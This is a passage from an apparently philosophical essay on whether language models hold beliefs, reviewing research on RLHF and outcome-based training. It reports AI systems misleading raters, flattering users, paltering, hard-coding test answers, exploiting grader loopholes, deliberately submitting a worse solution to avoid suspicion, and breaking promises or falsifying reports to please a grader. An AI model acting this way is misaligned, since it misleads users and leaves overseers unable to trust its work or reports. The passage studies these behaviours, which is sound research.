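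*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested whether ordinary training on ratings, without rewards designed to be exploited, makes this worse. The researchers knew the correct verdicts, so they could measure how accurately people judged a model's answers before and after the training. The models became better at convincing people without becoming better at the tasks. In programming, they learned to write partly incorrect programs that still passed every test the evaluators had devised. The programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for. On the theory we are considering, we should expect this if success meant passing the evaluators' tests rather than writing working software.

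A commercial example followed in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering. The company said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the reward that was keeping sycophancy in check. The users were rating real conversations, but nearly always before they could have learned whether the advice was any good.

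Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the effect more closely in *Machine Bullshit*. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without regard to whether it is true. Their assistants helped customers choose among three products in a simulated shop. For example, a customer might want a television with 8K resolution but see only the prices. The researchers varied what the assistant knew about whether the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted. The table shows how often one small model, Llama-3-8b, claimed that the product had the feature.

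| What the assistant knew | Before training on ratings | After |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Before the training, the assistant's claims depended fairly strongly on what it had been told. Afterwards, it said yes most of the time, whatever it had been told. Yes answers increased most when it had no information, which fits the example of the guesser. The share of answers that received the top satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%.

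Liang and colleagues think the assistant mostly stopped reporting the facts rather than losing track of them. They also asked the model the question about each feature in multiple-choice form and took the probability it gave to "true" as its internal belief. Their Bullshit Index is 1 minus the absolute value of the correlation between this probability and what the model tells the customer. It is near 0 if the claims consistently match or consistently contradict the belief, and near 1 if they are unrelated to it. The index rose by 0.285 after the training.

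The multiple-choice probability is just another model output, and later training can distort such probabilities, as we saw with calibration. Still, if the information shows up in one kind of answer and hardly affects another, the model evidently still has it. Success semantics explains why we learn so little from the sales talk. If a dishonest shop assistant only wants to please the customer, saying "it has 8K" works whatever the television is like, so we can't learn what he thinks of the television from that claim. We would learn more from which television he buys for himself.

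The study also counted paltering, which means misleading someone with literally true statements, such as praising a fund's past returns and leaving out its risks. After the training, paltering became much more common in the shop and more harmful. On a scale from −1 to 1, an answer that paltered lowered the customer's outcome by about 0.89, compared with 0.49 before the training. Raters who checked every sentence wouldn't catch this, because the sentences are all true even when they lead the customer to a worse outcome.

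The shop's figures may not generalise. A larger language model replaced the human raters during training, and the customers could not check the features, so the set-up was close to the worst case. The forms of misleading speech that the researchers measured rose by only about 8 to 10% on their broader set of 2,400 scenarios. Another language model did the counting, and people who applied the same categories often disagreed with one another.

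Newer work suggests that the problem extends beyond false statements. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier studies looked only for agreement with users' stated beliefs that could be checked against the facts. It studies what it calls social sycophancy, in which a model protects the user's self-image. If a user describes a quarrel and the model reassures her that she behaved well, a rater may have no fact to check, but the answer can still win someone's approval.

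### Rating the answer after the outcome

If the problem is that people rate answers too early, developers could collect the ratings later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) starts from the observation that an immediate rating depends partly on a prediction. When an assistant tells a customer that a television has 8K resolution, she rates the conversation partly by how happy she expects to be with the television, and the assistant has influenced that expectation.

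Suppose that buying the set is worth 1 to her if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't. After a false assurance, she thinks there is a 90% chance that it does, so she expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8 and gives a good rating. What the assistant tells her can raise the value she expects but not the value she gets, which is −1 because the set lacks 8K.

Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, adds a step before the rating. A simulated customer talks to the assistant and decides what to buy. A language model then simulates the outcome, for example by revealing whether the television meets the customer's requirement. The customer says which of two assistants she preferred only after learning the outcome. The researchers trained some assistants this way and others on immediate ratings, then tested both kinds with 200 people in the simulated shop.

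| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction once the outcome was known (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the purchase (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two assistants about equally until they found out what they had bought. Their immediate ratings of the first assistant did not correlate significantly with how good their purchases were, but their immediate ratings of the second did, so a high immediate rating of the second assistant was some evidence of a good purchase.

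The effect also extended slightly beyond shopping. Both kinds of training used only conversations from the shop, but on a set of tests for made-up facts, the average score was 0.44 for the original model, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training on hindsight ratings.

Hindsight training comes much closer to meeting our condition for counting users' success as the model's own. A disappointed customer lowers the reward, and nobody tells the assistant what it should have said. Different customers want different things, so no single sales pitch pleases them all in the end.

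But the customers' failures in training were simulated, so what the assistant learns depends on what the simulator contains. This does no harm in the shop, because the researchers made up the products and the list of features can't be wrong. In the case of the last train, though, if the simulator has the old timetable, its travellers will catch the 22:40 every night, and training will reward the model for sending people to a train that has already gone.

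Liang and colleagues argue that the method still removes the incentive to mislead in such cases, because the simulator's errors don't depend on what the assistant says. They show in theory that this holds even if the simulator is the assistant's own model of the world. This would help by stopping a model from hiding what it already represents. But checking answers against the model's own picture of the world can't reveal that the train timetable has changed. To tie the model's states to the actual train times, somebody has to check the trains at the station, and the result has to be used in training.

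Even real outcomes would not reveal every mistake. In the study with people, participants who bought a television learned whether it met their requirement, but those who bought nothing got no further information. So if an assistant wrongly says that none of the televisions has 8K, a customer who needs it buys nothing and never discovers the mistake. Ramsey's chicken is in the same position when it avoids harmless caterpillars, because nothing happens that could correct its false belief.

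## Does training on checkable outcomes supply the missing success?

In training on checkable outcomes, the reward depends on results such as whether a program passes its tests, so a model can't raise it by flattering anyone or by writing a program that merely looks convincing. Training on human ratings selects a model's states for being right about the world only where the raters can tell what is right. Training on outcomes might select for being right in more cases.

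### Eight attempts at one problem

Suppose the model has to write a program that counts the days between two dates. It makes eight attempts, each consisting of some written working followed by a program. A computer runs each program on a set of tests, such as whether it finds 366 days between 1 January 2024 and 1 January 2025. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if its program passes every test and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm then compares each reward with those of the whole group:

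advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

If two of the eight programs pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so a passing attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and a failing one −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make every token in a passing attempt more probable and every token in a failing one less probable, in proportion to the attempt's advantage. If seven pass, each passing attempt has an advantage of 0.38 and the failing one −2.65. If all eight pass, or none do, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from the problem. This method is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train DeepSeek-R1, a model released in 2025 that reasons at length before answering.

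Pretraining makes a model more likely to produce the word that somebody else wrote. In training on checkable outcomes, nobody supplies a correct program, and the model becomes more likely to repeat its own attempts that worked. This meets the half of Whyte's test for a simple desire that requires success to reinforce the behaviour that led to it. It doesn't meet the other half, which requires success to end the desire, because the reward comes after the attempt is over and so can't end a state that was driving it. But the training does meet our condition for counting users' successes as a model's own, which is that failures must change the states behind the answers without anyone supplying the right answer.

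### Tools and longer tasks

Many tasks now take several steps. For example, a coding agent can search a project's files, edit a file, run the tests and read the error messages. Its edits change what it will find when it next opens the file, so its outputs affect its later inputs. This is also true of a game-playing program's moves, but not of a pretrained model's predictions.

Training treats the text the model wrote in such a record differently from the text it received. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes agents that search the web before answering a question. The training algorithm treats their search queries as actions and makes them more or less probable depending on the reward. It leaves the search results out of this calculation because they come from the environment. Pretraining, by contrast, scores a model only on text it didn't write.

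Suppose one of the agent's internal states leads it to edit the file "calendar" because the program's mistake is there. The same state leads it to undo yesterday's changes to that file when the user wants a quick repair, and to name the file when the user asks what went wrong. All three outputs succeed only if the mistake is in that file. By Whyte's principle, the state's content is therefore that the mistake is in that file. The agent's surroundings consist of files and web pages, but the mistake's location doesn't depend on what anyone has written about it.

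Agents of this kind have become much better at paid work. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 to measure how often an agent's work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, from Anthropic, reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

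This is success at a wide range of other people's goals, as the theorem of Richens and colleagues requires. But the theorem applies only to an agent that does nearly as well as possible on every goal in a large set, and an average over projects doesn't show that. An agent that completes four projects in ten may have an accurate model of some kinds of work and hardly any model of others.

### What each kind of reward depends on

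| Task | What earns the reward | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | A proof checker accepts every step | The formal statement may not express what its author meant |
| Writing a program | The outputs match the expected ones on the tests | The program may fail on other inputs, or the tests may contain mistakes |
| Answering a question | The answer matches the key | The key may be wrong |
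| Forecasting an event | The stated probability is close to what happened | The source that settles the question may be mistaken |

If every test of the date program uses years from 1901 to 2099, a program with the rule "every fourth year is a leap year" passes, because the rule holds throughout that period. It would go wrong in 1900 and 2100, which are not leap years. A model that has learned this exception and one that hasn't get the same reward in training, so a state that represents the simpler rule does everything that training selected it for. Developers can fix this by adding 1900 to the tests, but better tests would not help if the reward depended on somebody's approval.

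A proof checker is far more reliable, but mathematics is an awkward subject for success semantics. The theory identifies a belief by the circumstances in which acting on it succeeds, and a mathematical truth holds in all circumstances. There is no situation in which 7 is prime and 11 isn't, so success conditions can't distinguish the belief that 7 is prime from the belief that 11 is prime. We could still distinguish the two states by the proofs that use them, but this relies on their role in reasoning, not on their success conditions. The problem applies equally to human mathematicians. It also means that even formalizing the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Anthropic's new models did in 30 hours, gives us little evidence about whether a model's states have world content.

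### Training on what happened

Forecasting is more informative because nobody has yet written about the outcome when the model answers. If asked whether a rail strike will begin before 1 June, for example, the model can't succeed by reproducing what careful writers say about the outcome.

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to read about a possible event and give a probability q that it would happen. The reward was the negative Brier score, −(q − y)², where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Like cross-entropy loss, the Brier score is strictly proper, so the model maximizes its expected reward only by reporting the true probability. When the model failed to give a usable number, one version of the training gave it a reward of −1, the worst possible, and another gave it −0.25, the same as for answering "50%".

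According to a survey by Xu et al. (2026), *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, one 14-billion-parameter model trained with scores of this type matched the reported accuracy of larger frontier models and was better calibrated. *FutureWorld* trained agents on questions that were still open. The agents searched for evidence, made forecasts and received rewards once events had settled the questions. The researchers saved a copy of the model after each of eight days of training and tested every copy on the same 500 questions. The forecasts improved over that period.

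Open questions also avoid the risk that a model has already read the answer. *AlphaBet* (2026) proves that a strictly proper score favours the probabilities that the available evidence supports, but the proof assumes that no information about the outcome has leaked. Xu et al. point out that resolved questions may appear in a model's pretraining data. A model that remembers reading about the strike can earn a high reward by recalling text, and in that case the argument for world content fails.

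A forecasting model's success still depends partly on what people write, because developers often use news reports to decide which forecasts were right. If every newspaper wrongly reported a strike, the model would do best by forecasting one. But this is a much smaller problem than the one with the Australian capital, where an outdated prediction could keep succeeding. A model that tracked only what people were writing in May would lose points whenever events in June surprised them. Reporters usually check whether a strike happened, so scoring forecasts against their reports can reward the model for being right about the strike itself.

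Unlike code, though, a forecast doesn't change the events that determine the model's reward. Whether the strike begins doesn't depend on the probability the model gives. The model's searches change what it reads next, but its final answer is in this respect still a prediction, scored against events instead of words. An agent that traded shares based on its forecasts would combine forecasting with action that affects its reward. Xu et al. note that nobody has yet tested whether the skill of one model trained on news questions carries over to trading with real money.

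### Rewarding confidence

Most training on checkable outcomes gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and we saw that this tends to ruin calibration. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a small change that fixes this. The model picks an answer according to its own probabilities, and its reward is the usual 1 or 0 minus the probability it gave that answer. If it was 90% sure, the reward is 0.1 for a right answer and −0.9 for a wrong one.

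In our earlier example, the evidence made option B 70% likely and option C 30% likely, and ordinary rewards pushed the probability of B towards 1. With the new reward, B earns 0.7 on average minus its current probability, and C earns 0.3 minus its own. Both averages reach zero when the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, and the push stops there. In general, if cₐ is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others, and pₐ is the model's probability for answer a, the average push is

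Σ (cₐ − pₐ)∇pₐ = −½ ∇ Σ (cₐ − pₐ)²,

where ∇ stands for the effect of small changes in the weights. The right-hand side is half of the push that would come from training directly on the Brier score.

This works when a model chooses from a fixed list. For open questions, Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had models write their reasoning, an answer and a confidence q. The reward was c − (q − c)², with c again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability p, the best confidence to report is p, and the average reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model also does best to give the answer most likely to be right. The first term is essential because, with the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with a confidence of zero.

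When a model's guess has a 25% chance of being right, this reward averages 0.06 if the model reports 25% confidence and −0.36 if it reports 90%. Damani and colleagues found that training with this reward substantially improved calibration with little or no loss of accuracy, including on kinds of questions that weren't in the training.

The choice of score matters too. By Schervish's theorem, each proper score amounts to a different mixture of bets. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained models on the same kind of news questions with five different scores. The model trained on the Brier score was best at distinguishing events that happened from those that didn't, while the one trained on the logarithmic score was best calibrated. Xu et al. add that rewarding a forecast for a single outcome can teach a model to rationalise. If something with a 5% chance happens, the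 attempt that confidently predicted it for bad reasons gets the highest reward. Such luck averages out over many questions, but it can make the written reasoning a poor guide to what the evidence supported.

### Passing the tests without solving the problem

A model can earn the reward for the date program with a program that doesn't count days. If the model can read the tests, it can write a program that looks up each tested pair of dates in a list and prints the expected answer. This is a success in training, although the program is useless for counting days.

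Models do behave this way. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* notes that current systems routinely write the expected answers into their programs, train on test data and play down problems to score well. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes training models in four environments with deliberate loopholes, such as letting a model evaluate itself. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had hidden code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests.

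If a coding model's states help it only by tracking what the tests expect, they are about the tests rather than the calendar, just as states selected by human ratings may be about the raters' opinions. But cheating often takes more knowledge than that. Anthropic has described a case in which a model got hold of the correct answers to a task without permission, then deliberately handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". To do that, the model needed one state that tracked the right answers and another that tracked what a suspicious person would conclude from them. If it had represented only what earns a high score, it would have had no reason to treat the two differently.

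Reward gaming is better evidence about a model's goals than about whether it has beliefs. A burglar who wants to avoid the police, for example, needs accurate beliefs about both the house and the police.

### Changing a belief to find a desire

It is hard to tell from a model's behaviour whether it is after the grader's approval or the user's goal, because both usually call for the same answer. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate the two by changing what the model believes.

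Researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents, including memos, news articles and style guides. For one copy, the documents described an automatic grader that rewards single quotation marks in code and company leaders who prefer double ones. For the other copy, the documents described the reverse. Both copies then did coding tasks that didn't mention quotation marks.

| What the documents describe | Model that wants to please the grader | Model that wants to please the leaders |
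|---|---|---|
| Grader prefers single, leaders prefer double | Single | Double |
| Grader prefers double, leaders prefer single | Double | Single |

This is Papineau's equation with two unknowns, except that the researchers set the belief themselves and worked out the desire from the action.

Several details make the inference safer. No document showed an AI model following anybody's preference, so the copies couldn't imitate an example they had read. The researchers put the information in training documents because a model that reads about a grader in its instructions may infer that it is being tested. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. The researchers also had to set two authorities against each other, because in an early trial with only European law's preference to go on, a model trained to please the company's leaders concluded that the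 leaders must support the law and adopted the style it favored.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a known authority. The method usually identified that authority, though a model trained to please users still sided slightly with the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run without safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader on average across 14 sets of coding tasks. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and leaders. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four sets of tasks the researchers examined most closely and uncertain on the other two.

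They also tested something more important than quotation marks, using a task in which a model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, and then can't finish its work without it. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
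|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The odds of breaking the promise were about twice as high in the first case as in the second for the early version, and about 68 times as high for the late version. A second task, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

The model in this experiment acquired its belief about the grader by predicting the next token of some documents, the kind of training that seemed to produce only text content. But when the late version writes single quotation marks to please the grader, it succeeds only if the grader really does prefer them, regardless of what is in the documents. The state and something like a desire together cause this action, so by Whyte's principle the state's content is that the grader prefers single quotation marks. The belief is false, because the researchers made the preference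 up.

The method doesn't fully remove both unknowns. A copy would show no difference between the two conditions if it never absorbed the documents, or if it absorbed them but was indifferent to the grader. The models often failed to recall the documents in some tasks, which may explain the weaker rise there. Højmark and colleagues tested whether later versions were better at learning from documents, or recalled more because they reasoned for longer, and concluded that neither explained the trend.

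The effect may also occur only in some training runs. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) used the same design on Olmo 3 and didn't find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after training on checkable outcomes.

Even where the effect is clear, it is hard to say exactly what the model wants. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward is only one of several closely related things such a model might want. For instance, a model that wanted to avoid being changed by training would also try to please its grader. In a comment on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, one of the researchers who studied o3's reasoning rejected the common view that o3 just wanted reward and preferred to say "we can't tell what it is".

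### Why variety may favour the grader

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, helps explain why one run might produce this desire and another might not. It sets out a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reached a similar hypothesis from a simpler model, in which enough variety could make up for reward-seeking being rare at the start.

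As a simplified example of how this could happen, suppose a model uses a trick specific to each environment in 10% of its attempts there, and works out what the grader checks in 1% of its attempts in every environment. Suppose also that both strategies earn the same reward, and that each round of training makes a rewarded strategy 5% more common.

- With one environment, both strategies grow at the same rate, and the trick stays ten times as common.
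- With 50 environments in rotation, each trick grows only when its own environment comes up, while the general strategy grows in every round. After 50 rounds each trick has grown by 5%, and the general strategy has become more than eleven times as common and overtaken them all.

But doing the task properly also works everywhere. Variety in training favors seeking the grader's approval over doing the task properly only where graders make mistakes that a model can exploit. With perfect graders, both strategies would earn the same reward, so training would not favor either.

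More training may therefore not give models definite beliefs. We need many different actions to work out what a belief is about, and varied training provides them. But if all these actions serve one desire, to satisfy the grader, then the belief that 1900 was not a leap year and the belief that the grader treats 1900 as an ordinary year lead to the same programs. We can tell these beliefs apart only in cases where the model acts for some other purpose or believes that the grader is wrong.

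### New abilities or old ones

Researchers disagree about whether training on checkable outcomes gives a model new abilities or mostly selects among those it already has. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after such training. The trained versions did better with one attempt at each problem, but the pretrained versions solved more problems with hundreds of attempts at each. Mingjie Liu and colleagues answered that much longer training lets a model solve problems that its starting version never solved, however many attempts it had.

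The method gives some support to the selection view. An attempt has to succeed before training can reinforce it. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred tries, a group of eight attempts has about an 8% chance of containing a success. If it succeeds once in ten thousand tries, the chance is less than 0.1%. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) makes the same point about traits in general, that a trait can't spread if no attempt displays it. *Neural Thickets* (2026) argues that versions of a model that are expert at particular tasks lie close to the pretrained model. Its method changes the weights at random, keeps the versions that do well and combines their answers.

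Yet selection can produce an ability that is new for practical purposes, even if it only makes a model more reliable at steps it could already take. Suppose a proof takes ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It will complete about one proof in a thousand. If training raises the rate for each step to 90%, it will complete more than a third of them.

If training creates a new state, both the information in the state and its usefulness come from outcomes, and the case for world content is fairly simple. If training selects an existing state, the information came from text. This doesn't rule out world content, because evolution also works on what is already there. Feathers probably kept animals warm before they helped any of them fly, but they now have a function in flight too. Coelho Mollo and Millière's two conditions allow the information and the function to have different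 sources: a state could carry information about leap years because people wrote about them, and have the function of carrying it because that made programs work.

Selection can also spread states that contributed nothing to success. *Trait Hitchhiking* trained a very small policy with GRPO, using rewards that depended only on the quality of its actions. A trait that tended to accompany good actions still became more common, and one that tended to accompany bad actions became rarer. The sound of a heartbeat spread in the same way, alongside pumping, and has no function of its own. So a state that becomes more active over training may have caused the successes or only accompanied them. Researchers could find out which by changing the state, as Li and colleagues did with Othello-GPT's representation of the board, and checking whether the programs then fail on the dates it is supposed to represent.

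## Do a deployed model's answers and choices flow from one belief?

On Whyte's principle, a single belief can combine with different desires to cause different actions, and they all succeed if the belief is true. We can check whether a deployed chat model behaves as if it had beliefs like this, however it was trained. Suppose it reads a patient's notes and says there is an 80% chance that he has kidney disease. If its outputs come from one belief, it should also recommend a test and accept a bet on the disease at even odds, but decline a bet where it could lose ten times as much as it could win. If it declines the even-odds bet, we have less reason to treat "80%" as the report of a belief.

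### Four conditions for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that we could identify stable beliefs in language models from behaviour alone. Economists can measure a person's confidence by offering her bets, but a model can't collect its winnings and may not care about money. But researchers can read and change every number inside a model, so Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four conditions that an internal state must meet, at least to some degree, to count as belief-like.

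| Condition | What it requires | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer | True beliefs should help explain why the model does so well |
| Coherence | If it marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it does the same for "the dog is to the left of the cup" | Otherwise we couldn't say which of two conflicting things the model believes |
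| Uniformity | We can read it in the same way whether the subject is cities, numbers or job applicants | We can then find out what the model believes on subjects we haven't tested |
| Use | The model relies on it, as one relies on a belief, in working out what to write | Beliefs guide action |

Accuracy and coherence together aren't enough to show that a model's internal state is a belief. We can test accuracy only on settled facts, and a state that tracked what most Westerners believe would be right about nearly all of them and fairly coherent. Requiring uniformity, meaning that the model represents truth the same way across domains, is partly a matter of convenience, because a model might track truth piecemeal, in ways that current methods can't detect.

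Use is the condition closest to success semantics. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. The model chooses the umbrella. Researchers then alter the state that marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true, so that it marks the sentence as false. If the model now chooses the newspaper, the state was guiding its choice, and the choice got worse because the state became false. Herrmann and Levinstein expect true beliefs to improve a model's performance whatever its goal, since deceiving people requires accurate beliefs as much as informing them does. Whyte makes a stronger claim, that true beliefs guarantee success.

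But the umbrella test starts with a state whose content we think we know and checks whether making that content false does harm. Under success semantics, we would work out the content from the choices, so we need to see many of them. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* also argues that finding a state with a belief-like role inside a model isn't enough unless we look at what the model does.

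### One number behind sixteen answers

In September 2026, the economist Alex Smolin and the computer scientist Bryan Wilder tested for the pattern using only the models' behaviour. Their paper, *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, covers nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, and 500 cases in each of three subjects.

- In the medical cases, the model reads the profile of a real patient from an American health survey and decides whether to screen for chronic kidney disease.
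- Werewolf is a game in which a few players are secretly werewolves and the rest try to vote them out. The model reads a transcript from one player's point of view and judges whether another player is a werewolf.
- In the scientific cases, it reads about a social-science experiment with two conditions and judges which produced the higher average result.

Each case came with 16 prompts. Three asked how likely something was, as a number, on a five-point scale or as a range. The other 13 asked for a decision. One asked only for the decision, such as whether to screen the patient, and the other 12 also stated what was at stake. For kidney disease they were as follows.

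| Screen if the chance of disease is at least | Bet on the disease | Cost of missing a sick patient, compared with screening a healthy one |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | Win 2 points or lose 1 | 2 times as high |
| 20% | Win 4 points or lose 1 | 4 times as high |
| 10% | Win 9 points or lose 1 | 9 times as high |
| 5% | Win 19 points or lose 1 | 19 times as high |

The instructions within each row call for the same choice. If the chance of disease is p, a bet that wins r points if the disease is present and loses 1 if it is absent gains rp − (1 − p) on average, which is positive when p is above 1/(r + 1). The same calculation shows when screening has a lower expected loss than not screening. Someone who thinks the chance is 25% should therefore say no to everything in the top row and yes to everything below it.

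These stakes stand in for desires, since we can't give a model a wish for money or a fear of missing a diagnosis. We can tell it what to count as a gain or a loss, then change the amounts while keeping the patient the same.

Smolin and Wilder then tried to explain all 16 answers to a case with one hidden number, z, between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. For a decision j, they assumed that the chance P of a yes follows

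ln(P/(1 − P)) = αⱼ + βⱼ ln(z/(1 − z)), with βⱼ above zero.

The values of α and β depend only on the prompt, so only z differs between patients. Because β is positive, a higher z always makes a yes more likely. Suppose that for the 4-point bet β is 3 and the model is equally likely to accept or decline when z is 0.2. It will then accept 83% of the time when z is 0.3 and 8% of the time when z is 0.1. The probabilities the model states when asked set the scale of z, because the formula assumes that they average to z.

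Smolin and Wilder tested the formula on patients they hadn't used to fit α and β. They estimated z from the three answers about likelihood and predicted the 13 decisions, then estimated z from the decisions and predicted the answers. They measured success by concordance, the chance that the prediction correctly ranks two patients who got different answers from the model. Guessing scores 0.5. Capable models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95 in all three subjects, and weaker ones scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number made hardly any difference.

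A formula fitted separately to each prompt might capture habits that have little to do with belief, so Smolin and Wilder also fitted a version in which α and β were the same for all 12 decisions with stated stakes and only the threshold changed. They fitted this version to two of the three kinds of instruction, two of the three subjects, or both, and tested it on the remaining kind, subject, or both. The predictions still put nearly every pair in the right order for the most capable models, but were much less accurate than before for weaker ones.

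The weaker models' choices also depended on the wording. They often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another form. This could be caution about betting, but the difference was largely absent in the strongest models, which switched from no to yes close to the probability the instructions implied.

This strengthens the proposal to let the prompt supply the goal, which didn't work for pretrained models. A capable chat model adjusts its choices to the stated goal much as a person adjusts hers to what she wants, whether or not it has goals of its own. If we take the instructed goals as given, we can apply Whyte's principle. Accepting the bet and screening the patient achieve these goals only if he has kidney disease, so the state behind both choices is about his disease.

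### When statements and choices disagree

Earlier work found much less consistency between models' answers and choices. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked each model how likely various future events were, then showed it the odds on a prediction market and asked it to bet an imaginary $100 in line with its beliefs. Each model bet on the side favoured by its stated confidence at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models often bet against that side in a majority of cases.

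The models had mostly passed a warm-up in which they bet on a fair coin that the market had mispriced. But the warm-up can't rule out that a model mistakenly bets on whatever it expects to happen. If a model gives an event a 60% chance and the market gives it 70%, the profitable bet is against the event, but a model making this mistake would bet on it. The mistake wouldn't show with a fair coin, because neither side is more likely. Smolin and Wilder's longer odds would reveal it, since a good bettor should sometimes accept 19 to 1 odds that a player is a werewolf even when the player probably isn't.

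When Pal and colleagues changed how the model should value its winnings, it usually still bet on the same side. Something fairly stable may therefore have been driving the bets, and the model's stated confidence may have been a poor measure of it.

In another experiment, the models answered trivia questions and could use a reliable search tool if they were unsure. They searched somewhat more often when their confidence was low, but for some models confidence and searching were almost unrelated. In a third experiment, a user told the models their answers were wrong, and they sometimes gave up answers they had been confident in and defended ones they had doubted.

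The percentage a model gives can be accurate on average without being the number that guides its choices. Asking for a percentage gave an average calibration error of 0.13, compared with 0.43 for the probabilities of the model's tokens. But the percentages agreed less well with what the models did, scoring 0.36 compared with 0.47 on a scale from −1 to 1. Pal and colleagues think this inconsistency is probably due to both poor measurement and unstable models.

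*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes a similar gap. Models reported useful levels of confidence but mostly went on answering even when the penalty for a mistake was high. If the penalty for a wrong answer is nine times the reward for a right one, a model that is only 60% sure should decline to answer.

Such a model may still believe its own "60%". An action depends on a desire as well as a belief, and training may have left the model with a tendency to answer that is too strong for a line about penalties to override. A contestant who loves talking might behave the same way while knowing exactly how unsure she is.

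Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, devised a test that makes no assumption about the model's preferences. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, asked them to diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide.

1. Once we know the stated probability, the decision should tell us nothing more about whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model says "30%" about a hundred patients. If 45% of those it diagnoses turn out to be ill, but only 20% of the others, its decisions draw on information that its statement left out.
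2. As the stated probability rises, the choices should shift towards those that are more worthwhile if the patient is ill.

Different desires can't explain a failure of the first part. A cautious doctor and a bold one may act differently when they think a patient has a 30% chance of being ill. But if that estimate reflects everything they know, neither can tell which of the patients given that estimate are ill.

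All four models failed the first part in all four medical settings. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by an average of about 15% for Llama 4 Scout, and by about 5 or 6% for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 with minimal and with extensive reasoning, which Yamin and colleagues counted as two models. The models did better on the second part, with one clear failure in 16 combinations of model and medical setting.

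| Study | Strongest models | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pal and colleagues | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Confidence measured in isolation, with bets, searches and replies to a challenge | Frequent conflicts |
| Yamin and colleagues | GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 | A stated probability with a diagnosis | Small gaps in the strongest models |
| Smolin and Wilder | GPT-5.6 Terra | One number, estimated from several answers, with the remaining answers | Close agreement in capable models |

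Newer models appear to be more consistent, but the studies' designs also differ. Smolin and Wilder estimated z from several answers, which averages out some of the noise in each one. They also tested whether one pattern ran through the answers, which is easier to satisfy than requiring every bet to be the best one. The change of method doesn't explain all of the improvement, because they used the same method on all nine models and the more capable ones did better. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together, so it was a good measure of whatever drives the choices.

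This may not hold for every subject. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* asked models to predict whether they would succeed at a task. All were overconfident. Newer and larger models generally weren't better at predicting which tasks they would complete, although the Claude models did improve.

### Is predicting the choices enough?

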